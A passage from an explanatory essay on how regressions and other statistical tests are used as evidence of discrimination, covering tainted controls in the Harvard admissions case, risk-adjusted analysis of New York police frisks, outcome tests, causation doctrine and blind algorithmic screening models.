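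Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the point with a small model in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half of a company's employees are Black and half are white, and half have diplomas. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and their chance of promotion rises with experience, from zero for the newest employee to 100% for the longest-serving. Race plays no part in the decision, and experience does not differ by race.

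Suppose 70% of the white employees and 30% of the Black employees have diplomas. The company promotes only diploma holders, and on average it promotes half of them, so 35% of white and 15% of Black employees are promoted. A regression that controls for experience alone gives a racial gap of 20 points. Controlling for the diploma as well reduces the gap to zero, however much data the analyst collects.

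The zero shows only that the company applied its diploma rule evenly. The 20 points measure the rule's effect on people with the same experience, which is what matters in a disparate impact claim.

Included-variable bias can still arise in a disparate treatment case. If managers chose the diploma rule to keep Black workers out, controlling for the diploma would hide their intent, because doing so assumes the disputed reason is genuine. An analyst should therefore report the gap with and without any control that the plaintiff calls a pretext.

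The bias usually makes discrimination look smaller, because analysts mostly argue over factors that count against the disadvantaged group. But it can also make discrimination look larger. If a company gave an unjustified advantage to applicants from a nearby town, most of whom belonged to group B, controlling for the town would make the company look harsher on group B than its decisions were.

### Ratings made by the accused

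The control most likely to mislead in a treatment case is one that the accused decision-maker created. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women do equally good work, but their supervisor rates 60 of the men and only 40 of the women as strong performers. He then promotes half of the people rated strong and a tenth of the rest, regardless of sex, so 34 men and 26 women get promotions. His ratings are what lawyers call a tainted control. Controlling for them reduces the 8-point gap to zero, although his bias caused the whole gap.

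Courts have recognised this problem since the 1970s. In James v. Stockham Valves & Fittings Co. (1977), a case about Black workers at an Alabama foundry, the employer's expert explained much of the racial pay gap by controlling for factors including skill level and merit ratings. The Fifth Circuit was not persuaded, reasoning that white supervisors had made the merit ratings and any racial bias in their judgments would carry over into the employer's analysis.

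Plaintiffs still need evidence that a control reflects discrimination. The women who sued in Ottaviani wanted to leave academic rank out of the regression on faculty pay because they believed the university had discriminated in assigning ranks. The Second Circuit accepted rank as a control, since the trial judge had found too little evidence of such discrimination. In Coates v. Johnson & Johnson (1985), the Seventh Circuit likewise accepted an employer's regression of dismissals that controlled for past discipline, because the workers had not persuaded the trial judge that the discipline was biased.

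Under Bazemore, an employer cannot defeat a regression merely by naming a missing factor. This approach similarly prevents a plaintiff from removing a control merely by calling it tainted. The rule is reasonable for pay scales and ranks, which leave records that the plaintiff can test, but it is harder on a worker whose supervisor rates people without giving reasons.

The best available way to test a suspect control is to use it as the outcome in a separate regression. In the example, regressing the ratings on sex and an independent measure of work, such as sales or error rates, would show that the supervisor rated women 20 points lower than men for the same work. Without such a measure, the analyst cannot tell a biased rating from an accurate one. Disparate-treatment law addresses a similar problem, since under Staub an employer may be liable when an unbiased manager relies on a biased supervisor's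 report.

### Harvard's personal rating

The best-known dispute over a tainted control arose in the 2018 trial of Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to the use of race in admissions, accused Harvard of intentionally discriminating against Asian American applicants. Admissions officers gave each applicant several ratings, including academic, extracurricular and athletic ratings and a personal rating for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. Asian Americans did better than white applicants on the academic and extracurricular ratings but worse on the personal rating.

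Each side hired an economist, and both ran logistic regressions on six years of applications. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought race had influenced it. He also excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and applicants on the dean's special list, because Harvard gave them large advantages that could obscure how it treated everyone else. He found a significant penalty against Asian Americans. For example, he estimated that an Asian American man from a family that was not poor, whose record gave him a 25% chance of admission, would have had a 35% chance if he had been white.

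Harvard's expert, David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, included the personal rating and the applicants Arcidiacono had excluded. He also estimated the model separately for each year and added controls such as parents' occupations. He found an average effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point, not statistically significant.

Card argued that the personal rating contained information from essays, interviews and recommendation letters that no other variable captured, so leaving it out would cause omitted-variable bias. Arcidiacono argued that including it would hide discrimination that occurred when officers gave the rating. To support this, he ran a regression with the rating as the outcome and found that Asian Americans received lower ratings than white applicants with similar records. The plaintiffs also pointed out that alumni interviewers, who had met the applicants,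 rated the two groups about equally.

Judge Allison Burroughs accepted that the difference in personal ratings was statistically significant under any reasonable set of controls. She thought letters from teachers and school counsellors might explain part of it, and in 2019 she ruled that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans. An appeals court affirmed in 2020. The Supreme Court reversed in 2023, holding Harvard's use of race in admissions unlawful, but did not decide which economist had chosen the right controls.

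In a later paper with Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom, Arcidiacono estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. Because Harvard admitted only about one in twenty of the applicants they studied, the increase is roughly one percentage point. Adding the personal rating to the model cut the estimated penalty by less than half, so the rating was not the only reason the two economists' results differed. Their models also covered different applicants.

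If the rating mixed real information that favoured white applicants with bias against Asian Americans, the model without the rating would overstate the penalty and the model with the rating would understate it. The true penalty would then lie between the two estimates. An analyst who reports only one of them has in effect decided whether the rating was fair, which was the question for the judge.

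### Replacing many controls with one

Most factors are only partly justified. As Jung and colleagues note, a high school diploma probably predicts job performance a little, even among employees with equal experience. If an analyst controls for the diploma, the test treats all the weight the employer put on it as justified, but if the analyst leaves it out, the test treats even the part that reflects job performance as unjustified.

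To avoid that choice, Jung and colleagues control only for each person's estimated chance of producing the desired result, such as doing good work if hired. The full method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps.

First, the analyst estimates that chance from all the available information. The method is called risk-adjusted because the chance is often a risk, such as the risk that someone is carrying a weapon. The analyst fits the model on people who received the decision, since nobody observes the work of a rejected applicant, and then uses it to estimate the chance for everyone.

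Second, the analyst regresses the decision on the group and the estimate alone:

decision = b₀ + b₁ × A + b₂ × estimated chance

The coefficient b₁ is the gap between people from different groups who were equally likely to produce the desired result.

In the version of the hiring example where recruiters pass 80% of certificate holders and 20% of other applicants in both groups, the certificate explains the whole 24-point gap. Suppose that a certificate and long experience each add 10 points to an applicant's chance of doing good work, but the recruiters ignore experience. In each group, half of the applicants with a certificate and half of those without one have long experience.

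| Chance of good work | Applicants | Group A passed | Group B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Certificate and experience | 80% of 175 | 80% of 75 |
| 70% | One of the two | 62% of 250 | 38% of 250 |
| 60% | Neither | 20% of 75 | 20% of 175 |

The groups fare equally at the top and the bottom. In the middle, applicants with only a certificate are as promising as those with only experience, but the recruiters strongly prefer those with the certificate, most of whom belong to group A. This creates a 24-point gap in the middle, which contains half of the applicants, and so a 12-point gap overall. The certificate's real value therefore justifies about half of the raw gap.

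Third, the analyst tests how far the result depends on errors in the estimates. Decision-makers often know things that the data do not record, such as how an applicant behaved at an interview. Jung and colleagues assume that the estimates differ from the true chances by no more than a certain amount on average:

(1/n) × Σ |true chance − estimated chance| ≤ ε

where n is the number of people and Σ means adding up over all of them. They then search for the true chances that would make the gap between the groups as large or as small as possible within that limit. The search also has to respect the data. For example, if a tenth of the people whom police searched in one group had weapons, the true chances for those people must average a tenth. If the smallest possible gap is still well above zero at a generous value of ε, missing information is unlikely to explain the result.

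### Police frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to the New York Police Department's stops and frisks of pedestrians. A frisk is a pat-down of a person's outer clothing, and the law allows it only to protect the officer's safety, if the officer suspects that the person has a weapon. The data cover 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011. For each stop, the officer recorded on a form the place, the suspected crime, the person's race and the reasons for the stop.

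Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. This ratio fell to about 1.2 after controlling for everything on the form that officers knew before the frisk, except obvious stand-ins for race such as hair colour. The plaintiffs in Floyd v. City of New York (2013) included a similar regression in their evidence. In that case, a federal judge found that the department had stopped people because of their race.

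For the risk-adjusted regression, the researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether an officer would find a weapon, then applied it to the stops from 2010 and 2011. The average estimated chance of having a weapon was 2.7% for white pedestrians, 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians and 1.5% for Black pedestrians. Among people equally likely to have a weapon, the odds of a frisk were about twice as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones.

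The risk-adjusted figure is higher than the raw figure because, among the pedestrians officers stopped, white pedestrians were the most likely to have weapons. Based on risk alone, officers should have frisked them most often. Omitted-variable bias in the raw comparison hid part of the disparity.

The regression with every control suffered from included-variable bias. One reason officers could give on the form was "furtive movements", which they recorded more often for some racial groups than for others but which was a poor predictor of whether a person had a weapon. Controlling for it treats it as a good reason to frisk someone. Officers also filled in the forms after each stop, so an officer's biased view of a pedestrian's movements could become a control that made the frisk look justified.

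The findings held up under fairly severe tests. In an earlier version of the analysis, officers would still have frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally risky white ones even if a hidden factor, such as a suspicious answer to an officer's question, had tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The newer version uses an average error of 0.7 percentage points to represent severe missing information, which is large relative to the average risk of 1.7%. The citywide result was more robust than the results for separate groups of precincts. In precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped were not white, an error of that size could have reversed the sign of the disparity or hidden one about ten times as large.

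A risk-adjusted gap does not prove disparate treatment. Jung and colleagues built 100 sets of simulated stops in which race had no direct effect on the chance of a frisk. Most still had a racial gap among equally risky people, because the simulated officers relied on poor predictors of weapons that were more common in some groups. In a disparate impact case, a risk-adjusted gap is evidence on the second step, which asks whether the employer's practice is justified. For a disparate treatment claim, the regression with many controls is closer to the legal question, as long as the controls are not tainted or pretextual.

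### Why the goal must be measurable

Frisks suit this method unusually well because the law gives them one purpose and officers record whether they found a weapon. Few other decisions are as simple. An employer, for example, may want skill, reliability and a willingness to stay, and may measure all of them through supervisors' reviews. If the reviews are biased against group B, the model will learn that B applicants are less promising, and the risk-adjusted regression will make the recruiters' preference for group A look justified. This bias is harder to notice than bias in a control because it is in the outcome the model predicts.

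Harvard's admissions officers wanted good scholars, but also athletes, musicians and a varied class, so they were not trying to maximise any single result that an analyst could look up later. An economist could have predicted grades or graduation, but Harvard would have objected that it was pursuing other aims, and the argument over which reasons were legitimate would have begun again.

The police may have had aims besides finding weapons. If officers frisked more readily in high-crime areas to deter crime, location might explain some of the disparity. Adding controls for the precinct and type of location reduced the odds ratio for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6 but left the ratio for Black pedestrians at about 2.0. Jung and colleagues allow such controls if someone can state a clear rationale, but warn that adding every available factor would reintroduce included-variable bias.

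A single figure can also hide differences between levels of risk. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones at every level. But they frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black ones when the chance of a weapon was low, and less often when it was high. Whether Black or Hispanic pedestrians fared worse overall depends on how the analyst averages across the levels, and disparate impact law gives no rule for that.

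### Judging decisions by their results

The outcome test avoids controls by comparing how often each group's accepted borrowers repay. It can mislead because it compares averages, as the earlier example of borrowers with 95%, 99% and 50% chances of repayment showed. A double standard affects people close to the cutoff, but the average also includes everyone far above it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

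The more familiar approach is a benchmark test, which compares how often each group receives the favourable decision, usually after adjusting for controls. The raw and adjusted gaps are both benchmark tests. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under one assumption, the outcome test and a benchmark test without controls cannot both be wrong. Under that assumption, if a group gets loans less often and its borrowers repay more often, the lender must be holding the group to a higher standard. Gaebler and Goel call the combination the robust outcome test.

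They assume that one group's share of the applicants with a given chance of repayment only rises or only falls as that chance increases. This normally holds if lenders find it about equally hard to tell good risks from bad ones in both groups.

To prove this, suppose that the lender holds the group to the same standard as the other group or a lower one. The group's applicants are, on the whole, either safer or riskier than the other group's. If they are safer, the assumption guarantees that at least as large a share of them clears any given cutoff, so their approval rate cannot be lower. If they are riskier, it guarantees that those who clear the cutoff are no safer on average than the other group's borrowers, so they cannot be repaying more often. Either way, at least one of the two tests does not point to discrimination.

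In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers in the other 64%, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the first group faces a higher standard. But the first group also gets loans more often, so the benchmark test points the other way, and the combined test correctly yields no finding.

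Both tests need this assumption. In the example with 95%, 99% and 50% chances of repayment, imagine that half of the white applicants have the 95% chance, 40% of the Black applicants have the 99% chance, and everyone else has the 50% chance. A lender who approves everyone above 90% lends to 50% of white and 40% of Black applicants, and its Black borrowers repay more often, so both tests wrongly indicate a double standard. If the two groups are the same size, the Black share of applicants falls from 55% at the 50% chance to zero at the 95% chance, then rises to 100% at the 99% chance. The assumption rules out this pattern.

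Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on data about online loans, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions, and found that it held approximately in all four. They then simulated thousands of combinations of cutoffs for different groups. The combined test was almost always right when it found discrimination, while the outcome test alone often identified the wrong group as favoured.

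They also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops that 56 California agencies made in 2022. Officers may search people whom they suspect of carrying contraband, so the warning signs are that officers search a group more often and find contraband in those searches less often. Both signs appeared for Black people at 33 agencies and for Hispanic people at 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches.

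The test uses only the direction of the two differences, so some agencies could meet both conditions by chance. If race made no difference to searches or their results, the test would still classify roughly a quarter of the agencies, or 14, as discriminating against Black people. The actual number was more than twice that, which is convincing evidence of a general pattern but does not prove that any one agency discriminated, particularly one with few searches.

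The test needs only four rates, two for each group, which many organisations already have. It does not estimate the size of the discrimination, and an inconclusive result does not prove that there was none. Gaebler and Goel found that it detects discrimination less often when the groups' underlying rates of success differ widely. It also requires honest records of outcomes, which are easier to get for contraband than for job performance.

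Gaebler and Goel define discrimination as applying different standards to different groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a bank applies one credit score cutoff to everyone, but the score underrates one group's chance of repaying. Members of that group then need a better true chance of repaying than other applicants to get a loan. The combined test can detect this, but its result would look the same if a loan officer had deliberately set a higher bar for that group.

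## From a significant coefficient to a finding of intent

Even with well-chosen controls, a regression yields only a coefficient and a standard error. To win a disparate treatment case with this evidence, a plaintiff must persuade a judge or jury that the gap is probably not due to chance, that it bears on her own rejection, and that her protected attribute caused that rejection.

### From a p-value to "more likely than not"

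A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the employer treated the groups alike. The civil standard of proof concerns the probability that the employer discriminated, given all the evidence:

p-value = P(gap this large or larger | no discrimination)

standard of proof: P(discrimination | evidence) > 0.5

Calculating the probability that a flagged employer discriminates requires two numbers besides the significance level: how common discrimination is among similar employers, and how often the test detects it. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 employers, 100 of which discriminate, and the test detects half of those. At the 5% level, it flags 50 of the 100 discriminating employers and 45 of the other 900, so 53% of the flagged employers discriminate. If only 50 of the 1,000 discriminate, the test flags 25 of them and about 48 of the others, so 34% of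 the flagged employers discriminate. A result significant at the 5% level can therefore make discrimination more likely than not in one group of employers but not in another.

Plaintiffs do not choose which employers to sue at random. If a woman sues after seeing a manager's hostile emails, discrimination is more likely from the start, but the p-value does not take the emails into account. Suppose a juror who has read them thinks discrimination is 40% likely, or odds of 2 to 3. If the observed gap is three times as likely with discrimination as without it, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. A gap can be that informative and still not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

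The p-value also depends on the choice of statistical test. Tobia imagines a company that gives a drug test to 45 white and 55 Black applicants, and more of the white applicants pass. One standard method gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.079. A court that treated 5% as a strict cutoff would accept or reject the same evidence depending on which method the expert used.

The 5% level is also easy to reach in a very large dataset. If about 30% of applicants pass, a one-point gap reaches the 5% level once each group has about 16,000 applicants. With a million in each group, a gap of 0.13 points is enough. In a dataset that large, a small flaw in the controls is a likely explanation for such a gap, even though chance is not. If the analysis omits a factor that raises the pass rate by 20 points, the groups need to differ by only 0.65 points in that factor to produce that gap. They would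 have to differ by 50 points to produce a ten-point gap. In a very large dataset, the size of a gap is therefore better evidence of discrimination than its significance.

### From a group to one person

In the certificate example, 70 of the 280 rejected B applicants without a certificate, or 25%, would have passed at group A's rate. This assumes that equal treatment would not have turned any pass into a rejection.

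The assumption makes 25% the lowest possible figure at group A's rate. Fairer recruiters might have passed more of the 280 and rejected some of the 70 whom the actual recruiters passed. At the extreme, they would have rejected all 70 and passed 140 of the 280, which would make the chance 50%, still not more likely than not. If group B's 20% rate was the normal one and recruiters were favouring group A, equal treatment might not have helped anyone in group B. The group figures alone therefore cannot show that any particular one of the 280 lost her place because of discrimination.

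Under the same assumption, the general formula for a rejected applicant's chance is

(fair pass rate − actual pass rate) / (1 − actual pass rate)

The probability that a rejected applicant would have been hired under equal treatment exceeds 50% only if the actual rejection rate is more than twice the fair one. Few employers that reject most applicants anyway could reach that level. Suppose an employer hires 2% of group A and, as a matter of policy, nobody from group B. Each rejected B applicant would have had about a 2% chance of being hired under equal treatment, although the employer discriminated against all of them.

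The Teamsters presumption deals with this problem by making an employer with a proven discriminatory policy justify each rejection. If the employer cannot show from its records which 210 of the 280 applicants would have failed anyway, it may owe relief to all of them. That compensates too many people, but it puts the burden on the party that made the decisions and kept the records. If each applicant instead had to prove her own case from the group figures, the employer would owe nothing, even to the 70 real victims. Paying each applicant a quarter of her loss would make the total correct, but such a formula is hard to use because the Supreme Court held in Wal-Mart that employers may defend individual decisions.

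### From a labor market to one employer

A similar problem arises when evidence about a whole labor market is used to judge one employer. In a correspondence test, researchers send matched fictitious applications to real vacancies, varying only a signal of the protected attribute, such as a name. These experiments usually show that employers call back Black applicants less often on average, but not which employers are responsible. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2021) develops a way to estimate the probability that a particular employer discriminates.

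Suppose researchers send each employer two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and 60 employers call back exactly two applicants. An employer that ignores race is equally likely to call any of the six possible pairs. If all 60 ignored race, about 10 would call only the two white applicants, 10 only the two Black applicants, and 40 one of each. Suppose the actual numbers are 24, 6 and 30. Then at most 36 employers can be ignoring race, because 36 such employers would be expected to produce all six cases in which only the Black applicants were called. They would also produce six of the 24 cases in which only the white applicants were called. Apart from sampling error, at least 18 of those 24 employers, or 75%, must therefore be discriminating.

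Kline and Walters (2020), in the working paper version, applied a fuller form of this method to earlier experiments. One experiment had sent four applications to each of 2,305 job listings for new college graduates, and the callback rate was 2.6 percentage points lower for Black-sounding names. Most employers barely discriminated, but a few did so heavily, and at least 17% discriminated against Black applicants. Among employers that called both of two white applicants and neither of two Black applicants, at least 85% discriminated.

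A second model, which assumed that some employers do not discriminate and the rest all do so to the same degree, put that last figure at 62%. This is below the supposed minimum from the first model, which shows how much the exact number depends on the assumptions, though both figures are above 50%.

An ordinary significance test did worse. With four applications per employer, a test at the 1% level would flag employers with only a 33% probability of discriminating, so most of the resulting investigations would be mistaken. With ten applications, a regulator that investigated only employers at least 80% likely to discriminate would find only about 7.5% of those that discriminate and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of those that don't. Among 1,000 employers, 170 of which discriminate, it would catch about 13 and wrongly investigate one or two.

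Larger experiments can do better. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Evan Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method designed to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%, or about one of the 23.

A court could not simply adopt these probabilities. Kline and Walters take the position of a regulator asking whether an employer treats groups differently in general, while a court usually has to decide what happened to one plaintiff. Their estimates also depend on how other employers behaved. From an experiment in Boston and Chicago, they concluded that at least 4% of the employers that called nobody back were discriminating, although those employers had treated all the applicants alike. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate, but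 as proof of liability it would hold an employer responsible partly for the conduct of others. The presumption in Teamsters rests on the employer's own record.

### But-for cause

Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" a protected attribute, so the plaintiff has to prove a cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which concerned employers that had fired workers for being gay or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the usual test of cause is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man because he is attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is also attracted to men, the man would have kept his job had he been a woman. His sex is therefore a but-for cause of the dismissal.

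An event can have many but-for causes, so an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another one. Liability also does not require the employer to dislike men or women as a group. The Court held that an employer discriminates if it intentionally treats a person worse because of sex, whatever its further motive. Proving that the attribute caused the decision therefore comes close to proving intent if a manager knowingly used the attribute, but a coefficient alone cannot show that anyone did.

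In Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media, decided less than three months before Bostock, a Black-owned media company claimed that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. The company sued under Section 1981, an 1866 statute that forbids race discrimination in contracts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiff must show that race was a but-for cause. Title VII's more lenient motivating-factor rule does not apply to these claims. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the plaintiff's burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit.

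The choice of rule matters most when an employer had two reasons and either would have been enough. Suppose a recruiter would have rejected a B applicant for lacking a certificate, and would also have rejected her because of her group. Removing either reason leaves the result unchanged, so neither is a but-for cause. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* criticises the but-for standard as too restrictive in such cases. She can still establish a Title VII violation under the motivating-factor rule, but a plaintiff in her position would lose under Section 1981.

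Statisticians express but-for cause as a comparison between two outcomes for the same person:

effect of group on person i = Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)

where Yᵢ(A) is 1 if the person would pass as a member of group A and 0 if not, and Yᵢ(B) is the same for group B. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. Researchers can at best estimate the average effect, either by assigning the cause at random or by comparing people who are otherwise alike. The 25% figure is an estimate of how many rejected B applicants have Yᵢ(A) = 1, and it cannot identify them. Correspondence tests and several definitions of algorithmic fairness use the same idea of cause, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out.

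The comparison also depends on what else the analyst changes. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) distinguishes the total effect of an attribute from its direct effect, which holds fixed the factors that the attribute influenced. If discrimination by a training college explains the whole difference in certificates, the total effect of belonging to group A is the raw gap of 30 points. The direct effect is the 14 points that remain after accounting for certificates, with group A's pass rates as the standard.

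The direct effect is closer to the question courts ask. In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel (1996), the Seventh Circuit asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". According to Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites that sentence to support a causal theory of discrimination.

### Can race be a cause?

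Many statisticians doubt that anyone can change a person's race and keep everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains their reasoning and adds her own objection. In their framework, a cause is something that an experimenter could, in principle, apply to a person at a particular time. Nobody can do that with race, which also comes before most other facts about a person. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy put on white make-up to see how New Yorkers would treat him as a white man. An otherwise identical white Murphy could not exist, because his education, speech and humour developed while he was living as a Black man.

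If this is right, nearly every control in a regression is partly a result of race. Controlling for a certificate removes some of race's effect from the estimate, but omitting it attributes to the employer what happened at the college.

Greiner and Rubin (2011) reply in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* that analysts should study perceived race instead. Perceived race acts on the recruiter from the moment they learn or guess an applicant's race, perhaps from a name. An experimenter can change the name. An analyst can control for anything settled before that moment, including the certificate. Anything recorded afterwards, such as the recruiter's interview score, may already reflect the applicant's perceived race, so it is a suspect control, like the merit ratings in the Alabama foundry case.

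The right controls therefore depend on whom the plaintiff accuses. If she says the interviewer was biased, the interview score is an outcome to explain. If she accuses only a manager who read the scores later, the score can be a legitimate control. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, writes that this distinction sometimes decides entire lawsuits. He also concedes that the approach works only for an identifiable decision-maker, such as a defendant company or a sentencing jury, and not for "all employers in the United States", who have no common moment of perception.

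Kohler-Hausmann accepts that this reply answers the statisticians' objections, but argues that it still rests on a mistaken view of race as a signal, such as skin colour or a name, that an experimenter can switch while the rest of the person stays the same. In her view, race is a social status created by slavery, segregation and other practices, and the signals matter only because of the meanings people attach to them. A court that requires comparison with an otherwise identical white person may therefore be asking for someone who hardly exists.

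Kohler-Hausmann's examples include sting operations in which federal agents recruited people to rob drug stash houses that did not exist. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases in New York was white. But a judge refused one defendant's request for evidence about how agents chose their targets, partly because he had not shown that any white person had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and not been targeted. Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report in that case.

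Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend the argument to perceived race. They imagine a prosecutor with files on a Black person and a white person, both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black person and surprising for the white person, so matching the files on location does not make the two people alike in the prosecutor's mind. An analyst who controls for location assumes that prosecutors ought to treat people arrested in the same place alike, which is a moral and legal judgment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend such judgments, but they do not reject statistical tests of discrimination.

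In much of employment law, courts have already made that judgment by requiring employers to apply their reasons equally to all races. A recruiter breaks that rule if he gives a B applicant less credit for the same certificate because of what he associates with group B. A regression with an interaction term can detect this without a theory of what race is. Kline and Walters observe that courts would probably treat an employer's use of racially distinctive names as a pretext, even if the employer saw them only as clues to family background.

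The objection is stronger where the law has not settled which differences matter, as with Harvard's personal rating. Kohler-Hausmann also notes that a highly segregated city may have few mostly Black neighborhoods that resemble any mostly white one in the relevant respects. A regression will still produce a coefficient for such a city, but the coefficient will depend on the equation's assumptions about neighborhoods that do not exist, and a larger sample from the same city will not fix that.

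## Why a blind model passes the regression test, and where pretext can lie

In the hiring examples so far, recruiters made the decisions, and a regression could detect if they treated two groups differently. Many models that score applicants, however, are blind, meaning that they do not receive the protected attribute as an input. An auditor who controls correctly for all of a blind model's inputs will always find an adjusted gap of zero, regardless of how the model affects each group or what its builders intended.

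### The zero coefficient

Suppose a model scores applicants like this:

score = 40 + 30 × certificate − 20 × college

Here "college" equals 1 for graduates of one local college and 0 for everyone else. Nearly all of that college's graduates belong to group B, and the model's builder added the penalty for that reason. An auditor who has every applicant's data runs the regression

score = b₀ + b₁ × A + b₂ × certificate + b₃ × college

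Linear regression chooses the coefficients that make the errors as small as possible. If b₀, b₂ and b₃ are 40, 30 and −20, and b₁ is zero, the equation reproduces every score exactly, so the regression will produce those values. In this extreme case of included-variable bias, the adjusted gap is zero even though the builder set out to penalise group B. Collecting more data would not help, because two applicants with the same certificate status and the same college always get the same score, whatever their group.

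A blind model therefore meets the 1973 opinion's requirement that an employer apply its criterion alike to members of all races. If the employer says at step two that an applicant's score was too low, its reason is true, and she cannot show that it relaxed the rule for other groups. The but-for test in Bostock doesn't help her either if she changes only her group, because her score stays the same. She has to apply the test to the builder's earlier decision to penalize a college. If the builder had not wanted to keep out group B, the model would have had no such penalty, and a graduate of the penalized college would have scored 20 points more.

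A zero coefficient on the protected attribute is still evidence that nobody secretly gave the model that attribute and that the employer did not run a harsher version for one group.

The regression can also err in the other direction. Suppose a different blind model gives 40 points to anyone with at least five years' experience and none to anyone else. In group A, 50 applicants have no experience and 50 have five years. In group B, 50 have none and 50 have ten years. Both groups average 20 points. An auditor who enters experience as a number of years assumes that every year adds the same amount, which the regression estimates at 4.8 points. Group B averages 2.5 more years than group A, so by that estimate it should score 12 points higher. Because the average scores are equal, the regression reports a gap of 12 points against group B, although the model treats people with the same experience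 identically. Replacing the number of years with a yes-or-no variable for at least five years' experience reduces the gap to zero.

Replacing recruiters with a model also affects the regression's standard errors. When recruiters decide, part of each error in the regression is chance, such as a recruiter's mood. A model usually returns the same score for the same application, so the errors come only from missing inputs or an equation of the wrong shape. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that the usual formula for the standard error is then unreliable. They compared it with a corrected formula on the prices of 34 Illinois car insurers, and the corrected standard errors ranged from 31% smaller to 78% larger. The false gap in the experience example would still be statistically significant after their correction, because it is about 13 times its standard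 error under either formula.

### Choices that come before the score

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that people often confuse. The trainer searches past data for the rule that best predicts some outcome, such as sales. The screener is that rule, which scores each new applicant. People decide which outcome the trainer should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. The screener follows mechanically from those choices, so a pretext has to be in them or in the employer's decisions about what score is high enough and whether its staff may overrule the model.

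A builder who wants to exclude a group can use proxies, which are inputs that stand in for the group. Innocent builders use proxies too, because so much correlates with race. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, quote a research director in Philadelphia's probation department: "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything." Correlation alone proves little, and a disparate treatment claim depends on why the builder chose the input. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* gives the example of a college that marks down applicants who combine high test scores with many hours of volunteer work, a combination it supposes is common among East Asian applicants. The college may consider the combination for other reasons, but not in order to admit fewer East Asians. The Supreme Court remarked in a 1993 case that "A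 tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews," and courts can presume intent when a proxy is that close to the group.

Leaving out an input can also bias a model. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an employer that collects rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. A model that receives the name of an applicant's high school but not her grades will underrate strong students from poor schools. A missing input has no coefficient to test, so a plaintiff would need the employer's records of which inputs it considered, or evidence of what similar employers collect.

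Withholding race from a model can preserve bias. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than their work deserves, only a model that receives race can learn that these students do better than their letters suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues would sometimes give the model race, though they concede that the law on this is not entirely clear.

The outcome that the trainer learns to predict is called the target. An algorithm at UnitedHealth, a health insurer, used the cost of a patient's care to measure how sick the patient was. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than white patients with the same illnesses, so the algorithm underrated their needs. Such an error can be unintentional, but an employer could also make one on purpose. A data-entry firm that wanted fewer women could train its model to predict hours at the desk instead of the amount of data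 entered, knowing that its female employees left earlier to look after children. A regression that controlled for the model's inputs would still show no gap between men and women.

Choosing a target leaves better evidence than most human decisions, because nobody can train a model without specifying what it should predict. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that chose on-time attendance as its target and says it values punctuality most. A plaintiff can compare that claim with years of performance reviews and promotions. If the firm never rewarded punctuality before, its reason looks false, much as it would if the firm had changed its explanation between the EEOC investigation and the trial. She can also ask how many women the model would have selected if the firm had used another outcome it had on file. A large difference would not prove intent, but the firm would have to explain its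 choice.

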